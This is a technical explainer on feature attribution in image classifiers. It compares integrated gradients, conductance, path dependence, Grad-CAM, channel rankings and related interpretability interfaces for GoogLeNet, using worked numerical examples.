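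The path can instead start from the average activation over many photographs, but then a detector can get credit for being inactive. Suppose a pointed-ear detector has an average activation of 0.4, is inactive on a photograph of a Labrador, and has an average gradient of −0.5 for the Labrador logit along the path. Its score is $(0-0.4)\times(-0.5)=0.2$, whereas it would be zero if the path started from zero activation. The scores explain the difference in the logit between this photograph and the average activation pattern, which may not occur in any real photograph.

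Expected gradients computes scores using many training images as baselines and averages them. The scores then sum to the difference between the output for the photograph and the average output for the baselines. Pixels that match one particular baseline value no longer automatically score zero, but the method needs more samples to converge, and someone still has to choose the set of images.

Experiments have not settled which baseline is best. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and measuring how fast the correct class's logit falls. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did well. A blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's result depends partly on whether it represents missing pixels the same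 way the test does.

### A straight line in the image bends in the hidden layer

The straight line can also run through the space of images, from black to the photograph. As the photograph fades in, each hidden layer follows a path of its own, which bends whenever a rectifier in the layers below switches on or off. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, called the resulting credit conductance. They defined it as the part of the pixels' integrated gradients that flows through a neuron. For hidden neuron $h_j$, pixel values $x_i$ and a baseline image $x'$, it is

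$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is ordinary path attribution in the hidden layer, along the curve that the fading image traces there. On the straight line through the images, $x_i-x_i'$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes. If the sum moves inside the integral, the chain rule gives

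$$\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dh_j}{dt}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt.$$

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) also derives attribution for an intermediate layer along such an induced curve. This makes the computation much simpler, because a program only has to run a series of partly faded images through the network, multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous image, and add up the products. Dhamdhere and colleagues had limited one of their experiments to 100 images because their implementation was too slow.

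The original formula is still useful for linking neurons to parts of a photograph, because its sum over pixels can be limited to one region. Lundstrom and colleagues did this with a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons of one layer by the credit that flowed through them from the right-hand light, then set the top 1% to zero. The classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the integrated gradients heatmap moved from the right light to the left. When they instead zeroed the top 1% by conductance for the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the heatmap became diffuse.

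The straight line in the hidden layer and the induced path can give very different scores, even from the same starting point. A detector may respond to a dim version of the photograph but not at full brightness. For example, suppose the target is $F=h_1h_2$, where $h_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 while $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then returns to 0. The induced path gives $h_1$ a score of 0.5 and $h_2$ a score of −0.5, although $h_2$ is inactive on the full-brightness photograph. The straight line in the hidden layer gives both a score of zero.

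The induced curve has the advantage that each set of activations along it comes from an actual image, even if a dim one. The straight line through the layer may pass through combinations of activations that no image produces, but it needs only the later layers and doesn't give credit to detectors that are inactive at both ends.

### Path dependence

Two paths with the same endpoints can divide the same total differently. Take $F=ab$ at $a=2$ and $b=3$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, so the target rises from 0 to 6. If $a$ rises first, $b$ is still zero, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero and $a$ receives no attribution. Then $b$ rises from 0 to 3 with a derivative of 2 and receives all 6. Raising $b$ first reverses the result. On the straight line, $a=2t$ and $b=3t$, so each unit receives $\int_0^1 6t\,dt=3$.

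A rectifier has the same effect. For $F=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ at $(1,1)$, the unit that rises first only brings the sum up to the threshold, so the second unit gets credit for the whole output of 1. On the straight line, the output starts to rise at $t=0.5$, and each unit gets 0.5.

| Credits for $(a,b)$ | $ab$ at $(2,3)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ first | (0, 6) | (0, 1) |
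| Raise $b$ first | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Straight line | (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gradient times activation | (6, 6) | (1, 1) |
| Ablation, one unit at a time | (6, 6) | (1, 1) |

All three paths satisfy completeness. Gradient times activation does not, since its scores sum to twice the output in both examples, but it correctly predicts the effect of removing either unit.

Curvature in the response to a single unit doesn't cause path dependence. With only one unit, as in $f(h)$, every path from 0 to 1 gives 0.993. The cause is interaction, meaning that the effect of one unit depends on the value of another. For two units, the difference between a unit's credit when it rises last and its credit when it rises first is

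$$F(a,b)-F(a,0)-F(0,b)+F(0,0).$$

This is 6 for the product and 1 for the rectifier. It is zero whenever the target is the sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$, even if those functions are nonlinear.

The straight-line path can also give all the credit to one of two nearly equal units. For $\max(a,b)$ at $(3, 2.9)$, it gives the same credits as gradient times activation, $(3, 0)$, because $a$ stays larger than $b$ along the path. At $(2.9, 3)$, the credits would be $(0, 3)$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that rectifiers and maxima can make integrated gradients change abruptly after a small change in the input. Averaging the two orderings at $(3, 2.9)$ gives credits of $(1.55, 1.45)$, which seems closer to how a viewer would describe two almost equally active detectors.

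In other cases, it is less clear which attribution is better. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$. The straight-line path attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the whole path. Averaging over the orderings attributes half to each variable, because the output stays at zero until both are present. The paper calls preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

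### Adjacent layers and layers near the output

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises path dependence as a possible objection to attribution as a whole and gives two reasons not to worry. It argues that the mapping between adjacent layers is "essentially linear". For layers further apart, it reports, without giving numbers, that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input.

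The argument about adjacent layers holds exactly if the target is a later unit's weighted sum before its rectifier. Each earlier unit then gets credit equal to its weight times its change in activation, whatever the path. The argument fails if the target is the unit's output after the rectifier. For example, a unit in the next layer with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and the credit each input gets ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the path.

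The path matters less the further the unit is above its threshold. At $(10,10)$ the same unit outputs 19, and the two orderings give $(9,10)$ and $(10,9)$, a difference of about 5% of the output. Negative weights can also make the path matter, even without a bias. For $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ at $(2,1)$, raising $a$ first gives $(2,-1)$, while raising $b$ first gives $(1,0)$ and hides that $b$ suppresses the unit. Attribution between adjacent layers is therefore safest for strongly active units, and an interface can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead of the activation. Neighbouring modules of GoogLeNet are also not quite adjacent layers, because some filters, such as the wider ones in mixed4d, read from a narrow intermediate layer that has its own rectifiers.

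The other claim is exactly right at the end of GoogLeNet, where the logits are a linear function of mixed5b, so all paths give the same attribution. It is an open question how quickly path dependence grows from mixed5b back towards mixed4d.

The closest measurements come from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who scored the filters in GoogLeNet's nine modules on 100 photographs using several methods. For each method, they compared the scores of the top ten filters with the drop in the logit when they ablated each filter separately. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. These are signed effects on one logit for one photograph, so 0.92 is good evidence that gradient times activation works as an estimate of the effect of ablating a single channel in this network.

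Agreement between gradient times activation and ablation does not show that the path is unimportant. In both examples in the table, the two agree perfectly, yet the credits depend on the path as much as they can. Ablating one filter at a time holds the others at their actual values, so it misses interactions that show up only when several filters change together. Dhamdhere and colleagues themselves warned that the test favours gradient times activation. The lower correlation for conductance would be expected if filters interact, but it could have other causes, and they did not report results by depth.

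Small classifiers were also trained on only the filters that each method ranked highest for a class. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty, it averaged 88% and 84%, respectively. So conductance was better at finding filters that identify a class, but worse at predicting the effect of removing one filter.

Shrikumar and colleagues ablated many neurons together, so interactions between the neurons could affect the result. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the scores. In the earlier of two layers, the average error was 458 for the path integral along the induced curve and 457 for gradient times the change in activation. In the later layer, both errors were about 255. Integrating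 along the path therefore made almost no difference, although they cautioned against expecting this elsewhere. DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with special rules for non-linear units, reduced the later layer's error to 146.

The smaller error in the later layer fits the 2018 claim, as does the earlier finding that importance estimates for concepts are more faithful near the end of a network. But the raw errors also depend on how large the effects were in each layer. Neither experiment computed one layer's credits along several paths. A test of the claim would need to compare credits across paths in each module from mixed3a to mixed5b.

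### Does anything single out the straight line?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* tries to narrow the choice by listing properties that scores should have. Scores should be complete, and a unit that never affects the target should get zero. If the target is a weighted sum of two functions, the scores should be the same weighted sum of the scores for each. Networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. The paper claims that only path methods have all these properties, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the costs of a service among its users.

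Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that no one's share is negative, and neither assumption holds for logits. In a neural network, a path that moves some units forwards and then back can have all the listed properties and still give a negative score to a unit that never lowers the target, as in the example with $h_1h_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by also requiring that no unit get a negative score if the target never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The only methods that meet all the requirements are then averages over paths on which no unit reverses direction.

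The repaired theorem still allows both orderings in the table and every mixture of them. Symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable units with equal values get equal credit, rules out each ordering by itself but not their average. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that other single paths satisfy all the original requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since given four sets of properties that single out integrated gradients. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition that also involves monotonicity.

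Another argument starts from the choice of coordinates. A hidden layer's channels are one set of axes for describing its activations, and a rotated set would describe them equally well. Suppose one of the rotated axes points straight from the baseline to the actual activations. The baseline and the actual activations then differ only along that axis, so it seems reasonable to give that axis all the credit.

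The straight line passes this test because it never moves along the other axes. Raising $a$ first in $F=ab$ fails it. The direction $(-3,2)$ is perpendicular to $(2,3)$, so the final activations have no component along it. The path still moves out along this direction and back, and gives the direction a credit of $-15/13$, or about −1.15. Raising $b$ first gives it about 1.15.

These two credits cancel in an average, but for other functions they don't. Let $s$ be the distance travelled along the straight line and $u$ the distance from it in some perpendicular direction, and take $F=-su^2$. Since $u$ is zero at both ends, integration by parts gives the credit for $u$ as

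$$\int -2su\,du = \int u^2\,ds.$$

If no unit reverses direction along the path, $s$ increases whenever the path moves, so the credit is positive for every path that leaves the line in this direction. Positive credits cannot cancel when averaged, so among all averages of paths without reversals, only the straight line gives zero credit to every perpendicular direction for every target.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the coordinates are arbitrary. In a network like GoogLeNet they are not entirely arbitrary, because the rectifiers act on each channel separately. Someone who treats the channels as the natural units could reasonably prefer to average over the orders in which they switch on. The argument is stronger for an interface that replaces channels with mixtures of channels, where it would be hard to explain to a viewer why a mixture absent from the photograph receives credit.

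### Objections to completeness

Gradient times activation also passes the coordinate test, so a path is needed only for completeness. It is unclear whether completeness justifies making the scores depend on a path, but it does give them a natural scale and lets an interface present them as shares of a logit.

The objection is that units can be jointly necessary. For $F=ab$ at $(a,b)=(2,3)$, removing either unit reduces the output from 6 to 0, so the two removal effects sum to 12. Scores that sum to 6 must understate at least one of them. The straight-line path gives $(3,3)$ both for $F$ and for $G=1.5a+b$ at the same point, but removing either unit from $G$ reduces the output by only 3. A viewer who sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart.

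A complete score also depends on the network's behaviour near the baseline, where almost every detector is inactive. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that, for the classifier it tested, the output for the correct class rises early on the path from the baseline to the photograph and then levels off. Much of the credit therefore comes from very faint versions of the image. The method avoids saturation by using these faint images, but they may be of little interest to someone who wants to know how the network treats the actual photograph.

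*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this complaint as a theorem. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages over orderings of features.

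Suppose someone sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, for instance that its output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of a correct decision when each description is true. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing with a coin. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the region in question and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, which includes piecewise linear ones.

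The proof constructs models that behave as required near the input, then changes them elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. For example, for a single unit, let $f_1(h)=h$, and let $f_2$ rise from 0 at $h=0$ to 1.5 at $h=0.5$ and then fall to 1 at $h=1$. At $h=1$ both functions give the unit a credit of 1, but increasing its activation slightly raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a floppier ear would make "Labrador" more likely, and a score of zero doesn't show that the logit is insensitive to the ear. The plain gradient does show these effects correctly when the change is small enough.

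The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods it covers might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, training ten networks on each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The image features were single pixels, so the results may not carry over to channels, which have a much larger effect on the output.

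The theorem limits what complete and linear scores reveal about behaviour near the input, but it does not count against using them to divide up a total. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves separately that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. That problem arises because different models can perform about equally well, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on a path.

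Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to any of ten features with a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Ablating a few displayed channels takes far fewer.

### New paths in 2026

Researchers have continued to look for better paths, mostly through the space of images. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) break the difference between the baseline and the photograph into patterns using singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. Their path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. They report less noisy heatmaps than the straight line gives, but state that their path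 is optimal only for reconstructing the image and that neither path guarantees faithfulness.

The same path could run through a hidden layer, with the 196 positions of mixed4d as rows and its 528 channels as columns, but the partial sums could contain negative activations, which the layer never produces.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces the moving point with a moving probability distribution, which starts as broad noise and narrows around the input. The method uses gradients of the network's average output over the distribution, and the scores sum to the change in this average.

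Their simplest experiment shows why the straight line can mislead. They added a small bump to an otherwise simple function of two variables and moved it in a circle around the baseline, always far from the point they were explaining. The integrated gradients for that point changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point. The new method reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. On photographs, the method came first or second on every measure they reported for two classifiers, with its largest lead on tests that use the sign of the scores. These tests also concern pixels, so they don't show which path would work best for channels.

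### Showing the spread across paths

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests that interfaces could show how path-dependent an attribution is, though its own diagrams don't. A simple version would draw a bar next to each channel's picture. One end marks the channel's credit if it switches on first, while the rest of the layer is at zero. The other end marks its credit if it switches on last, which equals its ablation effect. A tick marks the straight-line score. In the product example, each unit's bar would run from 0 to 6 with a tick at 3. For ten channels, this takes twenty runs of the later layers, plus one with every channel on and one with every channel at zero.

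A channel that switches on partway through the order can receive credit outside this range. An interface that combines the channels into a few groups can check every order. Six groups, including one for whatever the others leave out, can switch on in 720 orders, but these orders pass through only 64 different combinations of groups. Running the model once for each combination is enough to compute each group's lowest, highest and average credit over all the orders. The interface could then sort the groups by straight-line score and fade those whose credit changes sign from one order to another.

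The credits at both ends of such a bar are exact, although a viewer could easily mistake the bar for a margin of error around a true value. A long bar means that the channel's contribution depends on which other detectors are active. A bar from 0 to 6 would mean that the floppy ear detector raises the Labrador logit only in combination with something else, and the interface could then switch off the other groups one at a time to find out what. Some of the combinations will be unlike any that occurred in training, so part of a long bar may reflect the network's response to unfamiliar activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* raises the same problem for averages over orderings.

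## Views by spatial position and by channel

Adding up a layer's attribution scores at each position shows where in the image the evidence lies, and adding them up for each channel shows which detectors it came from. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes interfaces for both views.

### A picture for every position

In the spatial view, the 528 activations at each position of mixed4d form a vector $\mathbf{v}=A[x,y,:]$. A program starts from noise and optimizes an image to maximize the dot product between $\mathbf{v}$ and the activations that the image produces. The resulting picture combines everything the layer detected at that position. Over a Labrador's ear, it might show a floppy ear, short fur and the side of a head.

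The 196 pictures, arranged 14 × 14, form an activation grid that looks like a rough redrawing of the photograph. Grids for early layers show edges, and grids for later layers show parts of objects. These pictures depend on the photograph, unlike the channel pictures in a semantic dictionary, so the program has to make new ones for each photograph.

Google released a software library called Lucid with the article, and Lucid's *Activation Grids* gives the code. It warns that pictures optimized independently may not match their neighbours. For example, some dog snouts may face left and others right, because the same vector fits both. The remedy is to sort the positions into six overlapping groups with non-negative matrix factorization. Each picture is then a weighted sum of its own image and six images shared by the whole grid, and positions with similar activations use similar mixtures of the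 shared images. A picture can still take any form, but the optimization finds matching solutions more easily. A finished grid is therefore consistent partly because of how it was drawn, so snouts that all face left are weak evidence that the layer registered which way the dog was facing.

The pictures show the direction of each vector but not its length, so a cell over a blank wall can look as vivid as one over the dog's face. The interface corrects this by making the area of each cell proportional to the vector's magnitude,

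$$\|\mathbf{v}\|=\sqrt{\sum_c A[x,y,c]^2}.$$

If the magnitude is 40 at the ear and 10 on the wall, the wall's picture has a quarter of the area of the ear's. A large cell means only that the detectors responded strongly, so a patterned carpet could fill the grid with large cells and contribute almost nothing to the "Labrador retriever" output.

### Colours for a thousand classes

Attribution gives each grid position 1,000 scores $C_k[x,y]$, one for each class. Computing them with gradient times activation would take 1,000 backward passes. It is quicker to compute one directional derivative per position, which gives all 1,000 scores there because they are the rates at which the logits change as that position's activations all grow in proportion. The whole grid takes 196 of these derivatives.

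An ordinary heatmap can show the scores for only one class at a time. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead uses dimensionality reduction to make what it calls a multi-directional saliency map, which replaces the 1,000 scores at each position with a colour. One way to do this is to approximate the table of scores with three patterns:

$$C_k[x,y]\approx\sum_{j=1}^{3}U_j[x,y]\,V_j[k].$$

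Each $V_j$ is a pattern of classes, such as dog breeds, whose scores tend to rise and fall together, and $U_j[x,y]$ is the amount of that pattern at position $(x,y)$. If the dog pattern is orange and the cat pattern is blue, the cells over the dog turn orange and those over the cat turn blue. A few patterns can cover many classes because evidence for one dog breed is usually evidence for many others.

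The approximation keeps the largest differences and drops the small ones. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, it will separate dogs from cats but may merge Labradors with golden retrievers, even if the viewer cares about that distinction. The detail is still available, because the colours help the viewer choose a cell to point at, and the interface then lists the classes to which that position contributes most.

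Comparing attribution maps for several classes also helps to identify the regions specific to one of them. This is useful because *Hidden in Plain Sight* finds that maps for a single class often highlight broad regions with no clear connection to that class.

### Smoothing the gradient

The gradients of GoogLeNet are too noisy to make good spatial maps without correction. Part of the noise comes from max pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. The gradient then goes entirely to the position with the largest activation, even if its neighbour was almost as active. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shares the gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations. For a window with activations 3, 2.9, 1 and 0, where the target is the pooled value itself, the scores are:

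| Activation | 3 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the true gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Score with proportional sharing | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.14 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Average credit over all orders of switching on | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0 | 3 |

Proportional sharing gives nearly equal activations nearly equal scores and comes close to the average over all orders. But the scores no longer add up to the pooled value or correctly predict the effect of small changes. For example, raising the second activation from 2.9 to 2.95 leaves the pooled value at 3, although the corrected gradient predicts an increase.

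*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) applies the same rule to another gradient method and attributes the smoother maps to shares that change continuously with the activations. A post on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, implements the idea by replacing the maximum with the mean of the squared activations divided by the mean of their absolute values. This is an average in which each activation is weighted by its own size. Its gradient gives the proportional shares when the weights are treated as constants. Differentiating the weights as well would change the score for the activation of 1 in the table from 0.14 to about −0.10.

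The other problem is a checkerboard pattern, which arises because the pooling windows move two cells at a time. Windows three cells wide therefore overlap, and a cell can belong to one, two or four of them. Cells in more windows can collect more gradient, so the map alternates between strong and weak cells regardless of the photograph's content.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show the same effect with a convolution. They slide a 2 × 2 filter, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, two pixels at a time over a 16 × 16 image. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at every pixel that was multiplied by the negative weight and 1 everywhere else, although all the pixels have the same value.

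*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says only that it cancelled out the checkerboards, not how. Herdt and colleagues describe its method as Gaussian blurring, but they tried to remove the cause of the checkerboards instead. In one version, they averaged four slightly shifted copies of the gradient. In another, they trained smoother replacements for the layers that skip pixels, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

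They tested the maps by restoring the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred photograph, which should raise the class score quickly, and by deleting those pixels from the original, which should lower it quickly. On the ImageNet models, the replacement layers improved the restoring score by about 2% but worsened the deletion score by about 12%. Averaging shifted gradients improved the restoring score by less than 1% and worsened the deletion score by 16%.

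Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may depend on some pixels more than others because of how it skips positions. The checkerboard would then partly reflect how the network works, and a smoothed map would be easier to read but less accurate. They tested networks that shrink the grid with convolutions, so the loss of accuracy from smoothing could be different with GoogLeNet's max pooling.

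### Pixel maps, class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest pixel saliency map shows the derivative $\partial z_k/\partial x_u$ of the class's logit with respect to each pixel $u$. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that pixels are a poor unit of explanation because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness and contrast, and it has little to do with ideas such as "dog". Herdt and colleagues compared the best restoring and deletion scores of hidden-layer and pixel maps on four classifiers. The hidden-layer map did better in six of the eight comparisons, which supports using hidden layers.

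Class activation maps use the last convolutional layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced them for networks that end like GoogLeNet, with a linear layer applied to the channel averages. The map for class $k$ is

$$\text{CAM}_k[x,y]=\sum_c w_{kc}\,A[x,y,c],$$

where $w_{kc}$ is the weight that connects the average of channel $c$ to the class. In GoogLeNet, this is 49 times the gradient times activation score of each position in mixed5b, so it gives the exact relative contributions of the positions.

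*Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the method to networks with other final layers, and to other targets, such as a caption. It replaces the weights with gradients averaged over the $N$ positions and sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha_{kc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A[x,y,c]},\qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_k[x,y]=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c\alpha_{kc}\,A[x,y,c]\Big).$$

At mixed5b, the gradient for a channel is the same at every position, so averaging it has no effect, and Grad-CAM gives the class activation map, up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. In earlier layers, averaging can change the result completely. In the earlier example of how scores add up, position 1 has activations (2, 1) and gradients (0.5, −1), and position 2 has activations (0, 3) and gradients (0.4, 0.5). The average gradients are 0.45 and −0.25.

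| | Gradient times activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Position 2 | 1.5 | 0 (−0.75 before the rectifier) |

The two methods highlight opposite positions. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, which treats the channel as having the same effect wherever it is active, but in this example channel 2 lowers the logit at position 1 and raises it at position 2. Averaging suppresses checkerboard patterns, but a map of mixed4d should use the gradient at each position.

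*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limits of Grad-CAM. The rectifier discards evidence against the class, and the map is no finer than the layer's grid, which is only 7 × 7 at mixed5b. The paper also describes Ablation-CAM, which replaces $\alpha_{kc}$ with the fraction by which the logit falls when channel $c$ is set to zero. This avoids errors from the gradient, but it requires a forward pass for every channel and still gives each channel a single weight for the whole image.

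In *Grad-CAM*'s user studies, even coarse heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But all these maps overlay the result on the photograph without showing what the network detected there. The activation grid adds a picture of what the network detected at each position, although that picture blends all the detectors there, and the position's score sums their contributions.

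### Ranking the channels

The channel view shows detectors separately. A program adds up each channel's scores over all 196 positions, ranks the channels by total and displays feature visualizations of the highest. For an image of a Labrador, the top row might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

The opening figure of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this view to compare two explanations of one image, scoring channels of mixed4d for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Google's blog post on the article shows the same figure with a "net evidence" score for each channel, the difference between its two scores. If the floppy ear channel scored 1.2 for the Labrador and −0.4 for the cat, its net evidence would be 1.6. A fur channel that scored 1.0 and 0.9 would have net evidence of only 0.1, even though it would rank high in a list for either class.

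A short list also hides every channel below the cut-off. Many channels change the logit slightly, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours to examine them all. Together, the hundreds of hidden channels could account for more of the logit than ten displayed channels with large scores, so an interface should report the hidden channels' total score.

### Where a channel was active and where it mattered

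Adding up a channel's attribution over all positions removes all information about location. The interface restores some of it: when the user points at a channel's picture, a heatmap of that channel's activations appears over the photograph. The heatmap shows where the channel was active, which may not be where it affected the class.

Suppose the floppy ear channel has an activation of 3 on the dog's ear and 5 on a folded cushion, and the Labrador logit has a gradient of 0.4 at the ear and zero at the cushion. The channel's attribution score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, all from the ear. But the activation heatmap is brightest over the cushion, so a viewer who sees the two together would wrongly conclude that the score came from the cushion.

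To answer their question, the viewer needs a map of the channel's gradient times activation score at each position. The program has already computed these scores to rank the channels, so the map takes no extra passes through the network. It looks different for each class, and it needs two colours because some positions may count against the class. Unlike the activation map, it also inherits the gradient's errors and checkerboard patterns. Showing both maps would let a viewer see that the channel responded to the cushion but that the response had no estimated effect on the answer.

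### Finding a set of channels that is enough

A ranking scores each channel while the others stay as they are. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, ask how few channels can produce the class score by themselves. They use the same layer of GoogLeNet under another name, inception4d, and learn a mask $\mathbf{m}$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each of its 528 channels. Each number multiplies its channel at every position. For a chosen number of channels $n$, they look for the mask

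$$\mathbf{m}_n=\arg\max_{\mathbf{m}}\; z_k(\mathbf{m}\otimes A)-\lambda\,\|\text{sort}(\mathbf{m})-\mathbf{r}_n\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_n$ consists of $528-n$ zeros followed by $n$ ones. The second term compares the sorted mask with this list, which forces about $n$ values towards one and the rest towards zero without specifying which channels to keep. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1,500 during the first half of 300 optimization steps, so the search can try partial masks before it has to settle on a set.

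They repeat this for 21 sizes between 1 and 528 and choose the smallest that restores the logit to at least its original value. In their illustrated example, 25 channels are enough, which is less than 5% of the layer. The next smaller size they tried was 20, so the true minimum could be slightly lower than 25.

The other 503 channels may still have affected the logit. The mask can also remove channels that lower it. Suppose the logit is the sum of four contributions: 4, 3, 2 and −5. The total is 4, so the first channel is enough on its own, even though two others supported the class and the contribution largest in magnitude counted against it. When two detectors are interchangeable, the mask may keep either one and drop the other. A ranked view with signs would show all four channels in the example, while the mask may show only the first because it is enough to produce the same logit.

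The mask has the advantage of using the network's actual response when many channels change together, instead of a linear estimate. However, optimizing it takes thousands of steps per photograph, and switching off 95% of a layer puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

Fong and colleagues point out that a list of important channels means little to a person, so they turn the masked activations back into an image. This technique, feature inversion, finds the image $I$ that maximizes

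$$\big(\mathbf{m}\otimes A(x)\big)\cdot A(I),$$

where $A(x)$ holds the activations for the original photograph. The dot product covers every position as well as every channel, so the result is a single image that keeps the layout of the photograph, unlike the 196 separate pictures of an activation grid. They make one inversion with all the channels and another with only those the mask kept. Features that fade from the second image are ones the network could do without and still reach the original score. The comparison is visual, and they did not test whether people draw correct conclusions from it.

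They also make a heatmap by adding up the activations of the channels that the mask kept. Like the activation heatmap in the channel view, it shows where those channels were active and may be bright in places that had no effect on the class.

Averaging the masks over all the validation images of a class gives a ranking of channels for that class. Fong and colleagues show the top channel for two classes, using feature inversions and dataset examples, and describe the pictures as highly specific to the class.

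### Excitation and inhibition at the same position

A position's score can be zero because nothing happened there or because large positive and negative contributions cancelled. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, separate the two cases. They add the positive and negative scores separately:

$$\varphi^{+}[x,y]=\sum_c\text{ReLU}\big(C[x,y,c]\big),\qquad \varphi^{-}[x,y]=\sum_c\text{ReLU}\big(-C[x,y,c]\big).$$

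The ordinary position score is $\varphi^{+}-\varphi^{-}$. Their map colours positions red where the positive sum is large, blue where the negative sum is large and green where both are. Position 1 in the example above has contributions of 1 and −1, so it would be blank on an ordinary heatmap and green on this one.

Hamblin and colleagues' main example explains a hidden unit instead of a class. Unit 379 of mixed3b detects curves at a particular orientation, and the scores are for the layer before it. Plain patches of colour barely excite or inhibit the unit. In some other images, one curve excites it while a curve elsewhere inhibits it, so the map shows separate red and blue areas. In a third set, different channels excite and inhibit the unit at the same position. The researchers call images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at once "maximally tense".

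A heatmap is not enough to explain the third set, because it highlights the same place for both excitation and inhibition. The positive and negative scores are therefore used as two separate directions for feature visualization, producing one image of what excited the unit and another of what inhibited it. The input images for these visualizations were chosen because they left the unit's activation just below zero, where the two effects nearly balance and the unit would have responded without the inhibition.

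However, some of the cancelling may be unrelated to the image's content. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting features share units, which researchers call superposition. An unrelated feature may then excite a detector, and negative weights cancel the effect. Hamblin and colleagues reproduced this in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With twelve hidden units, each input contributed only to its own output, but with fewer units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

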